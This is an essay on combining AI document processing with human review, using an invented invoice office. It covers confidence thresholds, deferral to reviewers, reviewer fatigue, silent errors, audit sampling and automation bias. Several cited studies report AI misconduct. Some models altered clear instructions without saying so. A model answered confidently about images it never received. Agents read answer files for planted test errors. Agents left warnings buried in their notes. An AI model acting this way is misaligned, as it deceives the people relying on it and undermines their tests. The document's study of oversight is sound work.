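If an office tries fifty thresholds on the same set of checked invoices and keeps the one that performs best, that threshold's result is partly due to luck. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one set and test it, unchanged, on another. The second set has to be fairly large. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of straight-through invoices are wrong, the office would need to check about 300 of them at random and find no errors.

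More elaborate methods can put statistical limits on other quantities, such as the share of real problems that a system misses. Doku reviews several, including one that tests each candidate threshold as a separate hypothesis, so that a threshold that did well by chance is less likely to pass. The basic guarantees hold only if future cases resemble the test cases. Some versions adapt to gradual change, but Doku found that adjusting the threshold doesn't help if the signal measures the wrong thing.

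In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used held-out cases to study how much human review an AI system needs to meet a set standard. Their employer, Scale AI, sells services for training and evaluating AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the question. They tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It then chose one of four verdicts (yes, no, too little data, or medically ambiguous) and gave its confidence as a percentage.

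The reliability formula combines the cases that the system finishes alone with the ones that people review:

*R* = *Ca* + (1 − *C*)*h*.

Here *C* is coverage, *a* is the accuracy of the accepted cases and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. In the invented office, coverage is 0.85, and 8,350 of the 8,500 accepted invoices are right. Of the 1,500 reviewed invoices, 1,410 end up right, which is 94 percent. The result is

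*R* = 0.85 × 0.982 + 0.15 × 0.94 = 0.976,

or 97.6 percent, which matches the 240 errors left among 10,000 invoices.

Chatrath and colleagues set a reliability target of 76 percent. For each system, they used 375 audits to find the threshold that needed the least review while reaching 81 percent, five points above the target. They then applied that threshold to the other 375 audits. A system qualified only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its reliability was at least 76 percent.

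Two systems had almost the same accuracy without review but needed different amounts of it:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.681 | 0.601 |
| Share sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Share sent to review if reviewers were right 80% of the time | 41.6% | 68.8% |
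| Share sent to review if reviewers were always right | 25.6% | 27.2% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence scores were worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. An office that chose between the two systems on accuracy alone would miss this. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to AUROC, which measures that separation.

No clinician reviewed any of the referred cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90 percent of the time, whichever cases they received. They state this openly and repeat the analysis with other values, but the last two rows of the table show that the result depends heavily on this assumption. The gap between the two systems is 9.6 points under the main assumption, 27.2 points with weaker reviewers and 1.6 points with perfect ones. Using a fixed rate also leaves out the possibility that cases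 that are hard for a machine are hard for people too.

The assumption also caps the results. The accepted cases were always less than 90 percent accurate, so no combination of machine and reviewer could exceed 90 percent. To meet a target of 85 percent, every system had to send more than 90 percent of its cases to people.

Comparisons at a single target are also rough because some systems produce only a few different confidence values, so a small change in the threshold can send a large group of cases to review at once. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence scores were better, yet Qwen needed review for 61.9 percent of cases and MiniMax for 33.9 percent. Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave far more reliability than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced only five confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.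 Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets, which is sensible given that Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 also overshot 76 percent by several points.

GLM-5.2 needed only 10.9 percent review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2 percent, but it failed the held-out test because the lower end of that estimate's range was 72.5 percent. Across all systems and targets, 95 percent of the chosen thresholds passed with the five-point margin, compared with only 46 percent without it.

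A further analysis counted a correct verdict only if the system had also followed an acceptable process. This raised the average share of cases sent to review, across all systems and targets, from 53.0 to 69.8 percent. In the paper's results, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 both qualify for deployment, with 41.6 and 46.9 percent of cases sent to review, although Chatrath and colleagues write that the stricter criterion makes both undeployable. Three systems had to send every case to review: Gemini-3.5-Flash, Gemini-3.6-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had already had to do so in the main analysis.

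A reliability target is useful when people can't agree on what an error costs, but it still implies a price for each error fixed. If the hypothetical office raised its target from 97.6 to 98.8 percent, it would have to review every invoice and would pay $142 for each additional error it fixed.

### Two thresholds

Some decisions have two automatic outcomes. Suppose software estimates the chance that an invoice duplicates one already paid. It can pay the invoice when that chance is very low, reject it when the chance is very high, and send anything in between to a reviewer.

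The two thresholds follow from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose paying a duplicate costs $200 on average, wrongly rejecting a genuine invoice costs $40, and a reviewer costs $2 per invoice and is always right. Automatic payment is cheaper than review when the chance of a duplicate is below 2/200, or 1 percent. Automatic rejection is cheaper than review when the chance that the invoice is genuine is below 2/40, or 5 percent, which means the chance of a duplicate is above 95 percent. The review zone is therefore asymmetrical, running from a 1 percent to a 95 percent chance of a duplicate.

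Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study this arrangement when reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases, assuming perfect reviewers and perfectly calibrated scores. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, reviewing a case with score *p* prevents an expected min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors, which is highest at 0.5. The office should therefore start with the cases closest to 0.5 and work outwards until its reviewers can take no more.

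Their simulations are less useful for setting thresholds. The main measure counts only genuine positives that the system or a reviewer accepts. Moving the upper threshold can't change that number, since a perfect reviewer accepts the same positives that the machine would have. Muric and Minton report that the measure is fairly insensitive to the upper threshold and attribute this to the distribution of scores, but it follows from their formula. An office could maximise this measure by accepting everything, including every false match. Muric and Minton mention that an office can count all correct decisions instead. An office that handles payments should do this, preferably weighting each decision by its cost.

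### When reviewers run out of time

The cost rule may send reviewers more cases than they can handle. If the invented office has time for only 500 reviews a month, it can cover only the low band, which leaves 400 errors. Each additional review in the middle band would cost $2 and save $6.40 on average, because 20 percent of those invoices are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors. While the shortage lasts, the office should treat each review as costing $6.40, because that is the saving it gives up by not using the time for a middle-band review. Extra reviewing time is worth the same $6.40 per review.

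Sorting the queue by confidence score is a common way to ration reviews, but it ignores the size of the possible loss, so the invoice most likely to be wrong isn't always the one to check first. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, checking an invoice with an 80 percent chance of being right and a possible loss of $40 saves an expected $6.40. Checking one with a 94 percent chance of being right and a possible loss of $400 saves an expected $19.20.

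Reviewers also differ in skill and price. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that chooses among several experts, where using an expert can cost a fee plus a penalty if the answer is wrong. Suppose a clerk costs $2 and is right 90 percent of the time, while a tax specialist costs $8 and is right 99 percent of the time. If an error costs $40, the clerk is cheaper, with an expected total cost of $6 against $8.40 for the specialist. If an error costs $400, the specialist is cheaper, at $12 against $42.

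Learning such a rule from examples normally requires every expert's answer to every training case, which is expensive if the experts are people. DeSalvo and colleagues' method asks at most one expert about each case and skips cases that are unlikely to improve the rule. In their experiments, it matched the accuracy of the standard method with fewer than 40 percent of the queries. However, it needs training cases with known right answers, which an office would have to establish first.

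### Learning to defer

A low score means that the machine may be wrong, but a person may do no better, for example when the scan is ruined. Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate how likely the machine and the reviewer each are to succeed on a case, and give the case to the one with the higher chance. In the cost rule, this replaces the single number *h* with an estimate for each invoice. The system learns to make this estimate from past cases for which it has the document, the reviewer's answer and the right answer.

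For example, the machine's confidence may be 80 percent for a handwritten delivery date, which reviewers read correctly 75 percent of the time, and 90 percent for a discount, which they read correctly 99 percent of the time. A rule based only on the machine's confidence would send the date to a person first. Learning to defer also accounts for the reviewers' accuracy, so it would send the discount to a person and leave the date to the machine.

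*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines why a person should ever do better than a model. If both had the same information, a perfect model would be at least as good as any reviewer. A reviewer can beat even that model with information the model lacks. A clerk might remember that the warehouse sent back ten of 40 chairs, or call the supplier to ask about an unfamiliar bank account.

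The router, which assigns cases, usually doesn't have this information either. Suppose the machine is right about one kind of invoice 85 percent of the time. The clerk knows the background to half of these invoices and is right about those 99 percent of the time, but is right about the rest only 65 percent of the time. On average the clerk is right 82 percent of the time, so the router keeps all the invoices for the machine. If it could distinguish the two halves, it would send the clerk the first half, and overall accuracy would rise from 85 to 92 percent.

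Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even a router with calibrated estimates makes the best assignments only if it can distinguish the cases the person handles better from those the machine handles better. The more specialised the person's knowledge, the finer the distinctions the router has to make. In the extreme, the router would need nearly all of the person's knowledge, and the office might then no longer need the person. If the person relies on facts that the system never receives, no amount of training on the same data can make up for the missing facts.

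An office can improve routing by giving the router more information, such as a record of which clerk deals with which supplier. It could also let clerks claim invoices they know something about. Another option is to combine the machine's answer with the person's, which uses knowledge the system doesn't have. However, this takes a person's time on every case, and a main reason for having a threshold is to avoid that.

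### Reviewers who tire

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) collect evidence that a reviewer's accuracy changes through the day, though all the calculations above treat it as constant. They cite a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancer-free cases that the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. In a public set of labels for small photographs, Mou and colleagues found nine people who had passed the attention checks but were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session.

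Changes in a reviewer's accuracy are a serious problem for a fixed threshold. If accuracy falls from 97 to 90 percent over the afternoon, the right threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.85. An office that keeps it at 0.92 pays for reviews of invoices scored between 0.85 and 0.92, which the machine would have handled more cheaply.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, include fatigue in the routing decision. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases the reviewer has handled in a session. They assume that the reviewer's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines. In one example, it rises from 90 percent to nearly 100, then falls towards 70. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to send to the reviewer, within upper and lower limits on workload. Because each case adds to the reviewer's fatigue, it can hold back a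 moderately difficult case so that the reviewer is fresher for a harder one later.

FALCON was more accurate than four existing methods at every level of coverage on four sets of images. The reviewers were simulated, and their fatigue followed the kind of curve FALCON had trained on, though FALCON also handled patterns outside its main training. The simulated reviewers didn't recover during a session, and they did no worse on difficult images than on easy ones. Real clerks can take breaks, which may be a better way to deal with fatigue than letting more invoices through unchecked.

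Mou and colleagues do not assume a particular curve. One version of their system learns a separate routing rule for each point in a session, and the other also tracks whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. They tested both versions with accuracy patterns from three of the people who had labelled photographs, then tested the second version on those people's real answers. It improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over a rule that ignored time, though with only 200 answers from each person, the smallest gain could be due to chance. The other two experiments, on chest X-rays and abusive tweets, used simulated reviewers. For the X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the fatigue so that differences between the methods would show.

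Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of a reviewer's accuracy. In the simulations based on the three labellers, removing all feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. An office might therefore get much of the gain by measuring average accuracy at different hours and changing the threshold on a schedule, though nobody in these studies tried this with invoices. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer's accuracy departed from the usual pattern, as in an unexpected dip.

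That feedback is hard to collect because the system can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on cases it sends to that person, and only after somebody establishes the right answer. If it classifies a reviewer as tired and stops sending them cases, it can't detect when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending that reviewer an occasional case to check. They also warn that managers could use a running record of each person's mistakes to monitor staff, and say it should be used only for routing.

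## How do wrong results get through without anyone noticing?

Nobody in the invented office looks at the 8,500 invoices that go straight through, so nobody knows that 150 of them are wrong. These silent failures have little in common except that the scores and checks did not flag them. An error can arise before, while or long after the software reads a page, and the timing affects which later control can find it.

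### Confident misreadings

Suppose a plumber sends a $900 bill numbered 1083, and the model reads 1088 with a confidence of 0.99. The office has no purchase order to compare the bill with, and 1088 is an ordinary invoice number, so the office pays. A month later the plumber resends the bill by mistake, and the model reads the number correctly. The software looks for an earlier payment of invoice 1083, finds none and pays another $900.

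Look-alike characters cause enough trouble at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, that its researchers trained a model to tell them apart. In *FinixDoc*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected look-alikes for more than 4,500 common characters and swapped a few into correct text to make realistic wrong answers for training. They also warn that when a photograph is too poor for anyone to read reliably, current models tend to fill in what such documents usually contain, so the result looks plausible but has no basis in the image. They would prefer a blank to a guess, but leave it to future work to develop a way for models to decline to answer.

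### Values that pass every check

If the chairs arrive in January but the office records their cost in December, the cost is in the wrong year, even though the order, receipt and invoice still match and the books still balance.

In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) studied errors like this in the accounts of 30 invented Brazilian companies. They generated a year of records for each company, planted two errors in them and recalculated the totals that depended on those errors. One error broke a structural rule, such as a posting entered twice. The other was a matter of judgement, such as a cost in the wrong period or a private expense charged to the company. A rules program caught 28 of the 30 structural errors but none of the judgement errors, because it had no rules for them. Theodoro and Theodoro note that such rules are possible in principle, but somebody has to think of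 the error first.

Adding a language model had disappointing results. In a later experiment with 60 companies and a stronger set of rules, an agent found 9 more real errors but raised 123 false alarms, so staff would have had to look into about 14 false alarms for each extra error.

As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may be hard to notice. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested 20 agents on building financial spreadsheets. The 12 Claude and GPT agents got the final calculation wrong on fewer tasks than the other eight. However, 85 percent of their failed attempts came from misreading the instructions or poor professional judgement, and only 13 percent from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the other agents, the figures were 52 and 47 percent. Some agents' spreadsheets paid staff a full month's salary twice a month, an error that can occur even when all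 the arithmetic is correct.

### Errors made before the checks

Suppose the furniture supplier sends one PDF with the chairs invoice on page 1 and a separate invoice for desks on page 2. The software mistakes page 2 for an attachment to the chairs invoice. It reads $6,480 from page 1, and everything matches the order and the goods receipt.

The desks invoice now has no record, so it has no confidence score to compare with a threshold and isn't among the 10,000 invoices in the monthly figures. Counting pages wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the software has assigned both pages to a file. The office would need to check that every page in a file carries the same invoice number, or compare the ledger with what arrived in the mailbox.

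### Changed forms and rules

If a supplier redesigns its invoice and prints the delivery date where the invoice date used to be, the software may keep reading the same spot and record the wrong date. It may not flag an error, because both are valid dates.

Fixed rules can also stop working when a form changes. In another test by Theodoro and Theodoro, some delivery stamps had the month written as a word. The rules program didn't recognise that date format and missed all 15 planted errors that depended on it. A language-model agent found all 15, but only 20 of 45 errors in three other categories that the researchers had reworded.

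The rules program gave no warning about those 15 stamps, which looks the same as finding nothing wrong. Agents can cause the same confusion. In the 30-company test, two agents could run the rules program themselves, but in 38 to 42 percent of attempts they used all 60 permitted steps without reporting any errors. An office should therefore run its fixed checks automatically and record whether each one finished.

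When the office changes its rules, it has to update everything that depends on them. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that updated a report to define a late flight as one delayed by at least 15 minutes, but left a flight with a 15-minute delay marked as on time. In another task, the same agent produced a spreadsheet with the right average, but as a fixed number instead of a formula, so it will be wrong as soon as somebody changes the data.

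### Missing values

Software often fills an empty field with a default, such as 30 days for payment terms or US dollars for the currency. If a Canadian supplier's invoice shows $6,480 without naming the currency, the office may pay in US dollars. If the Canadian dollar is worth 72 US cents, it would overpay by about US$1,800. A check that compares only the numbers on the invoice and the order would find no difference. The safer design leaves the field blank, sends the invoice to a reviewer and records whether each value came from the page or from a default.

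A language model can also invent a value when the document is missing. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, reports an OpenAI test in which the model o3 answered questions about deleted images 86.7 percent of the time. Newer models have replaced o3, but file uploads can still fail without warning. Hetzscholdt suggests having systems report what they actually read.

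Some models change clear instructions. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without saying so in 42.8 percent of them and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the other 13 models combined. Copying a total from a page leaves less room for this, so the risk is greater where an office lets an agent write to suppliers or update their payment terms.

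### Repeated edits and DELEGATE-52

Ledgers, price lists and supplier files stay in use for years, and software may edit them hundreds of times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research test of how much damage such editing does.

The test uses pairs of instructions that should cancel out. For example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one ledger in date order. If it does both jobs perfectly, the result matches the original, so the researchers don't need an answer key. They wrote a comparison program for each of the 52 professional domains, which range from accounting to music notation. For a recipe, the program ignores the order of the ingredients but penalises a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter.

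Each model went through ten pairs of edits, or 20 edits in all. The documents were a few thousand words at most, accompanied by related files that the model didn't need. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, including these five:

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
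| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |

The three best models lost an average of 25 percent of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50 percent. Short trials could be misleading, since Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. Models did best on Python code, which 17 of the 19 preserved almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98 percent of the content in only 11 of the 52 domains.

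The average loss was 25 percent, but about 80 percent of the damage came from a few pairs of edits that each caused a loss of at least 10 points. More than 60 percent of Gemini's runs had no loss that large. An office that checked only two or three edited files might therefore find them nearly perfect and trust the rest.

Whether a check catches damage also depends on the type of damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it in place. Counting the entries in a ledger would reveal a deleted entry but not an altered one. Adding up the amounts would reveal most changed amounts, but not an expense moved to the wrong category.

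Larger documents fared worse. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4 percent of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9 percent of those with 10,000. Splitting and merging files were among the hardest tasks. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent when it was given tools for running code and editing files, though Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up rather than a polished product.

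Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification prompted by the attention the paper received, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It puts the loss at roughly 19 to 34 percent for strong models and under 1 percent for Python. The test didn't measure whether models completed tasks or satisfied users. The clarification adds that working systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is fair. An office can compare a file before and after each edit and reject changes that nobody asked for, a check the test didn't include.

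### Newer systems and longer jobs

The models in DELEGATE-52 are now several versions old. Wu and Wu tested more recent systems on a related problem, making every required change to a set of office files without changing anything else. On the 50 hardest tasks, each involving a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document, WorkBuddy delivered valid files 46 times, Doubao 50 times, and OpenAI's Codex, using the model gpt-6-sol, 49 times. None of the deliveries met all the requirements.

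The zero on the hard tasks partly reflects a very strict automatic checker. On the easy tasks, Codex made all 50 requested changes but failed eight times because a hidden worksheet had become visible. No human panel judged whether the results were acceptable, and the 50 hard tasks are variations on four scenarios. But even ignoring any other alterations, no system made all the required changes on any hard task. Codex averaged 44 points out of 100 for those changes. All these files opened normally, so an office that only checked for a valid file would have accepted them.

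A single long job can also go wrong partway through. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) gave seven openly available models long lists of records and asked them to repeat a simple operation on each, such as adding numbers or sorting codes. As the combined length of input and output grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, average accuracy fell by 62.8 percent. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, dropped from 90.9 to 55.4 percent accuracy and completed only 41 of the 240 longest documents without an error.

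The wrong results often looked right, such as a correctly sorted list of codes that weren't the ones in the record. When records had no identification numbers, skipping one could also shift every later result to the wrong record. On a supplier's statement, that would put each later amount next to another invoice's number. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning or used its lowest setting, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do. Even so, the precautions they recommend are easy to take: numbering the records, saving results in batches and splitting long jobs into small ones.

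In bookkeeping, errors can carry forward because each month starts from the previous month's balances. AccountingBench, by the research group Penrose, tested models on closing the books of a real software company month by month for a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models were typically within 1 percent of a human accountant's balances after the first month. Later, their balances were off by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, then struggled to correct the entries.

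Those were 2025 models, and tests of newer ones measure slightly different things. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol run a simulated company over a long period, but it tests business decisions rather than bookkeeping. The 101 questions from the accounting software company DualEntry cover month-end work one task at a time, so an early mistake can't affect later tasks.

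Benchek and colleagues also tested separate month-end tasks, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the grading criteria on average. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes one way that models fail these tasks. A model may detect a discrepancy early on, then leave it out of the final journal entry or contradict it. The warning then appears only in the agent's working notes, which the office is unlikely to read. Repeating Penrose's year-long test with current models would show more directly whether they still accumulate errors.

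### Which controls find which errors

An office can look for silent failures by checking a random sample, planting errors, comparing its books with other people's records and listening to complaints. No single method would find all the examples above.

| Error | Check of a posted invoice against the original | Supplier's monthly statement | Complaint from the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber's bill paid twice | Yes, if the checker compares the invoice number | Yes | Unlikely, since the plumber has an extra $900 |
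| Chairs recorded in the wrong year | Yes, if the checker looks up the delivery date | No | No |
| Desks invoice lost in the chairs file | Only if the checker reads the whole file | Yes | Yes, once payment is late |
| Canadian invoice paid in US dollars | Yes, if the checker knows the right currency | Yes | Unlikely |

### Audit samples

An audit sample is a set of straight-through cases picked at random for a person to check. If a share *p* of all straight-through invoices is wrong, the chance that *n* random ones contain no errors is about (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1 percent error rate and 300 invoices, that chance is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent, so 300 checks without an error give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. For other sample sizes, that limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of invoices checked.

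In the invented office, about 1.8 percent of straight-through invoices are wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about five errors on average, and the chance of finding none is about half a percent. Finding five errors would still give only a rough estimate of the error rate, with a 95 percent range of about 0.5 to 4 percent, or about 45 to 330 wrong invoices a month.

The calculation assumes that the checker catches every error, but people miss some. If the checker catches 80 percent, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.25 percent. A sample drawn from the ledger also can't include the lost desks invoice, so some checks should start from the mailbox.

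Random samples are good at estimating the overall error rate but poor at finding small clusters. Suppose one supplier sends 20 of the 8,500 straight-through invoices and the software misreads all 20. In a random sample of 200, each of them has a chance of about 2.4 percent of being picked. The chance of missing all 20 is

(1 − 200/8,500)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.62,

or 62 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one, the office would need to check about 1,180 invoices, which costs about $2,360 at $2 each. Repeating the sample of 200 every month also works eventually. The chance of missing the supplier six months in a row is about 6 percent, but by then the office will have processed 120 of its invoices wrongly.

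Even if the office picks one of the 20, that invoice will appear among three or four unrelated errors, so the office has to look at other invoices from the same supplier to find the pattern.

### Sampling by queue and by supplier

Stratified sampling divides cases into groups and takes a separate sample from each, so that a small but risky group gets enough attention. Wang and colleagues use a version of this to produce training data for their document reader. Their system uses several signals, including agreement between models and the number of broken rules, to put each page in one of three queues. People correct every page in the must-review queue and check a sample of the spot-check queue. Pages in the auto-accept queue need no human check.

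Suppose the invented office adopts the same queues and has time for 200 audit checks. The reviewers' 1,500 exceptions become the must-review queue, and the 8,500 straight-through invoices split in two:

| Queue | Invoices | Wrong | Audit checks | Errors expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot-check | 500 | 60 | 100 | 12 |
| Auto-accept | 8,000 | 90 | 100 | About 1 |

A simple random sample of 200 invoices would include only about 12 from the spot-check queue, and only one or two of those would have errors. Taking 100 from that queue gives the office enough errors to see what is going wrong.

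To estimate the overall error rate, the office has to scale each sample's result up to its queue. If it found 12 errors in one sample of 100 and 1 in the other, it would estimate 12 percent of 500, or 60 errors, in the first queue and 1 percent of 8,000, or 80 errors, in the second. The total is 140 errors, or about 1.6 percent of the 8,500. Adding the two samples together would instead give 13 errors out of 200, or 6.5 percent, which is far too high.

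An office that saved money by sampling only the spot-check queue would never see the 90 errors in the auto-accept queue, where the software's confidence scores are highest. Sampling by queue doesn't solve the problem of the single bad supplier either. If that supplier's 20 invoices all have high scores, they are in the auto-accept queue, and 100 checks there have about a 78 percent chance of missing all of them, compared with 62 percent for a simple random sample of 200.

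Dividing the sample by supplier works much better for this. If the office has 150 suppliers, it can check one invoice from each. That is certain to include one of the 20 and leaves 50 checks for other purposes. If only half of the supplier's invoices were wrong, one check would find an error half the time and two checks about 76 percent of the time. An office with thousands of suppliers can take them in turn, starting with new ones and those that have just changed their forms.

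### Planted errors

An office can also create invoices with known errors and see whether its controls catch them. It might change a bank account number, bill the same repair twice or hide a second invoice in a PDF. This tests the controls against rare and expensive errors without waiting for them to occur, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. Even if the controls catch all 30 planted errors of one type, they could still miss up to about 10 percent of such errors. The test has to end before the payment run so that the office doesn't pay the fake invoices.

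Planted errors are useful only if the software can't recognise them as tests. Theodoro and Theodoro had this problem twice. In their first experiment, the agents could open a file with information about the planted errors, and they read it in most of the runs the researchers inspected. In a later experiment, the selection of scanned documents could be a clue that a company's records contained an error. A system that looked at the scans had seemed to beat a simple rules program on noisy pages, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers rebuilt the companies without that clue. Fake invoices in an office would have the same flaw if they all came from "Test Supplier Ltd".

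The same method can test the checks. Wu and Wu gave their automatic checker 50 files that had the requested edit plus one unrelated change, and it rejected all 50. It also accepted all 50 reference answers, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything.

### Outside records and complaints

Reconciliation compares the office's books with records that somebody else keeps. A supplier's monthly statement is especially useful because it lists the invoices the supplier believes it sent, including any that the office lost. The desk supplier's statement would show the invoice for the desks as unpaid, and the plumber's would show the second $900 as a credit.

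Bank statements are less helpful for catching misread invoices. Comparing them with the ledger would reveal a payment that nobody recorded, or one whose amount differs from the ledger, but not an error made before the payment. If the office records a duplicate bill of $900 and pays it, the ledger and the bank statement agree. Outside records also can't settle questions that concern only the office, such as which year or department should bear a cost.

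Complaints are free to collect, but they come late and mostly from people who have lost money. Suppose 30 of the month's 150 silent failures underpay a supplier, 30 overpay one and the other 90 affect only the office's own records. If every underpaid supplier complains and no overpaid one does, the office hears about only one in five of the errors, all of them underpayments. Similarly, insurance customers may dispute a wrong refusal but have little reason to report a payment they shouldn't have received.

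## Do reviewers catch the errors they are shown?

Reviewers in the invented office fix 360 of the 450 misread invoices they see each month and approve the other 90. That 80 percent catch rate is an assumption. In experiments, the rate depends heavily on the kind of mistake and on who is looking for it.

### Wrong figures in company reports

The large experiment closest to invoice review is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 2,784 people in the United States check ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it, and participants marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on errors that language models had made on such tables. They counted only the answers for the last seven tables, four of which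 came with a wrong figure.

| Error in the suggested figure | A similar error on an invoice | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | $6,840 instead of $6,480 | 82% |
| A number from the wrong row or year | Last month's balance entered as this month's total | 77% |
| A number that breaks the written rules for the task | A total with tax in a field meant for the net amount | 31% |

The participants were online workers given three screens of instructions. An experienced accounts clerk would know the rules better, and should therefore catch more than 31 percent of the errors that break a rule. But the difference in catch rates between kinds of error matters, because better software changes the mix. Suppose 300 of the office's 450 errors are wrong digits and 150 break a rule. At the rates in the table, reviewers would catch about 65 percent of them. If a new model then removed 200 of the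 digit errors, reviewers would catch only 51 percent of the remaining 250, even though they were working as before.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, for example by approving $6,840 when the page shows $6,480. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem, such as the desks invoice on page 2 of the chairs file, because the system didn't flag it.

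De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that much of the research on this bias concerns pilots. A clerk can take another minute over a page, while a pilot has to watch instruments as the aircraft keeps moving, so the two kinds of error carry over to office work better than any error rates measured in a cockpit.

Beck and colleagues found signs of the bias in clerical work. A week before the task, 1,230 of their participants answered questions about AI and automation, and those with a more favourable view later accepted more of the wrong figures. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, and were more accurate overall. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is a correlation, so an office can't assume that making its clerks more suspicious would make them more accurate.

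Paying for accuracy had no clear effect. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being in the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the other half. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been trying as hard as they could.

### A value already in the box

Anchoring is the tendency to be influenced by the first value one sees, whoever supplied it. A clerk who distrusts the software may still read a smudged 3 as an 8 because the box already contains an 8. Researchers can measure this only by comparing people who see a suggestion with people who don't, so Beck and colleagues, who had no group without suggestions, could not measure it.

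*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) did have such a group. Its 18 participants, recent medical graduates and senior medical students, each spent about eight hours marking the medical terms in hospital notes and giving each term a label from a list of more than 400,000. This task is closer to coding invoices than to diagnosing patients.

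In the first part of the study, some participants got a list of ten suggested labels for each term they marked. For one group, the researchers removed the right label from some lists that would normally have contained it. Many in that group chose a similar but wrong label, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. They marked and labelled 53 percent of the affected terms correctly, compared with 76 percent for people with the full list or no list.

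In the second part, the software marked and labelled about three-quarters of the terms in advance, and 15 percent of its labels were wrong. The median participant accepted 17 percent of the wrong labels. Ten people accepted the label "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough, although they could see the definition with one click.

These experts corrected most of the wrong labels in front of them. They did worse with the terms the software had left unmarked, finding 58 percent, while people who worked without suggestions found 74 percent. The 74 percent is a rough figure because only three people worked without suggestions in this part. However, participants with suggestions also found fewer such terms than they had in the first part, while those without found slightly more. In the exit survey, everyone with suggestions believed the software had made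 the unmarked terms easier to add.

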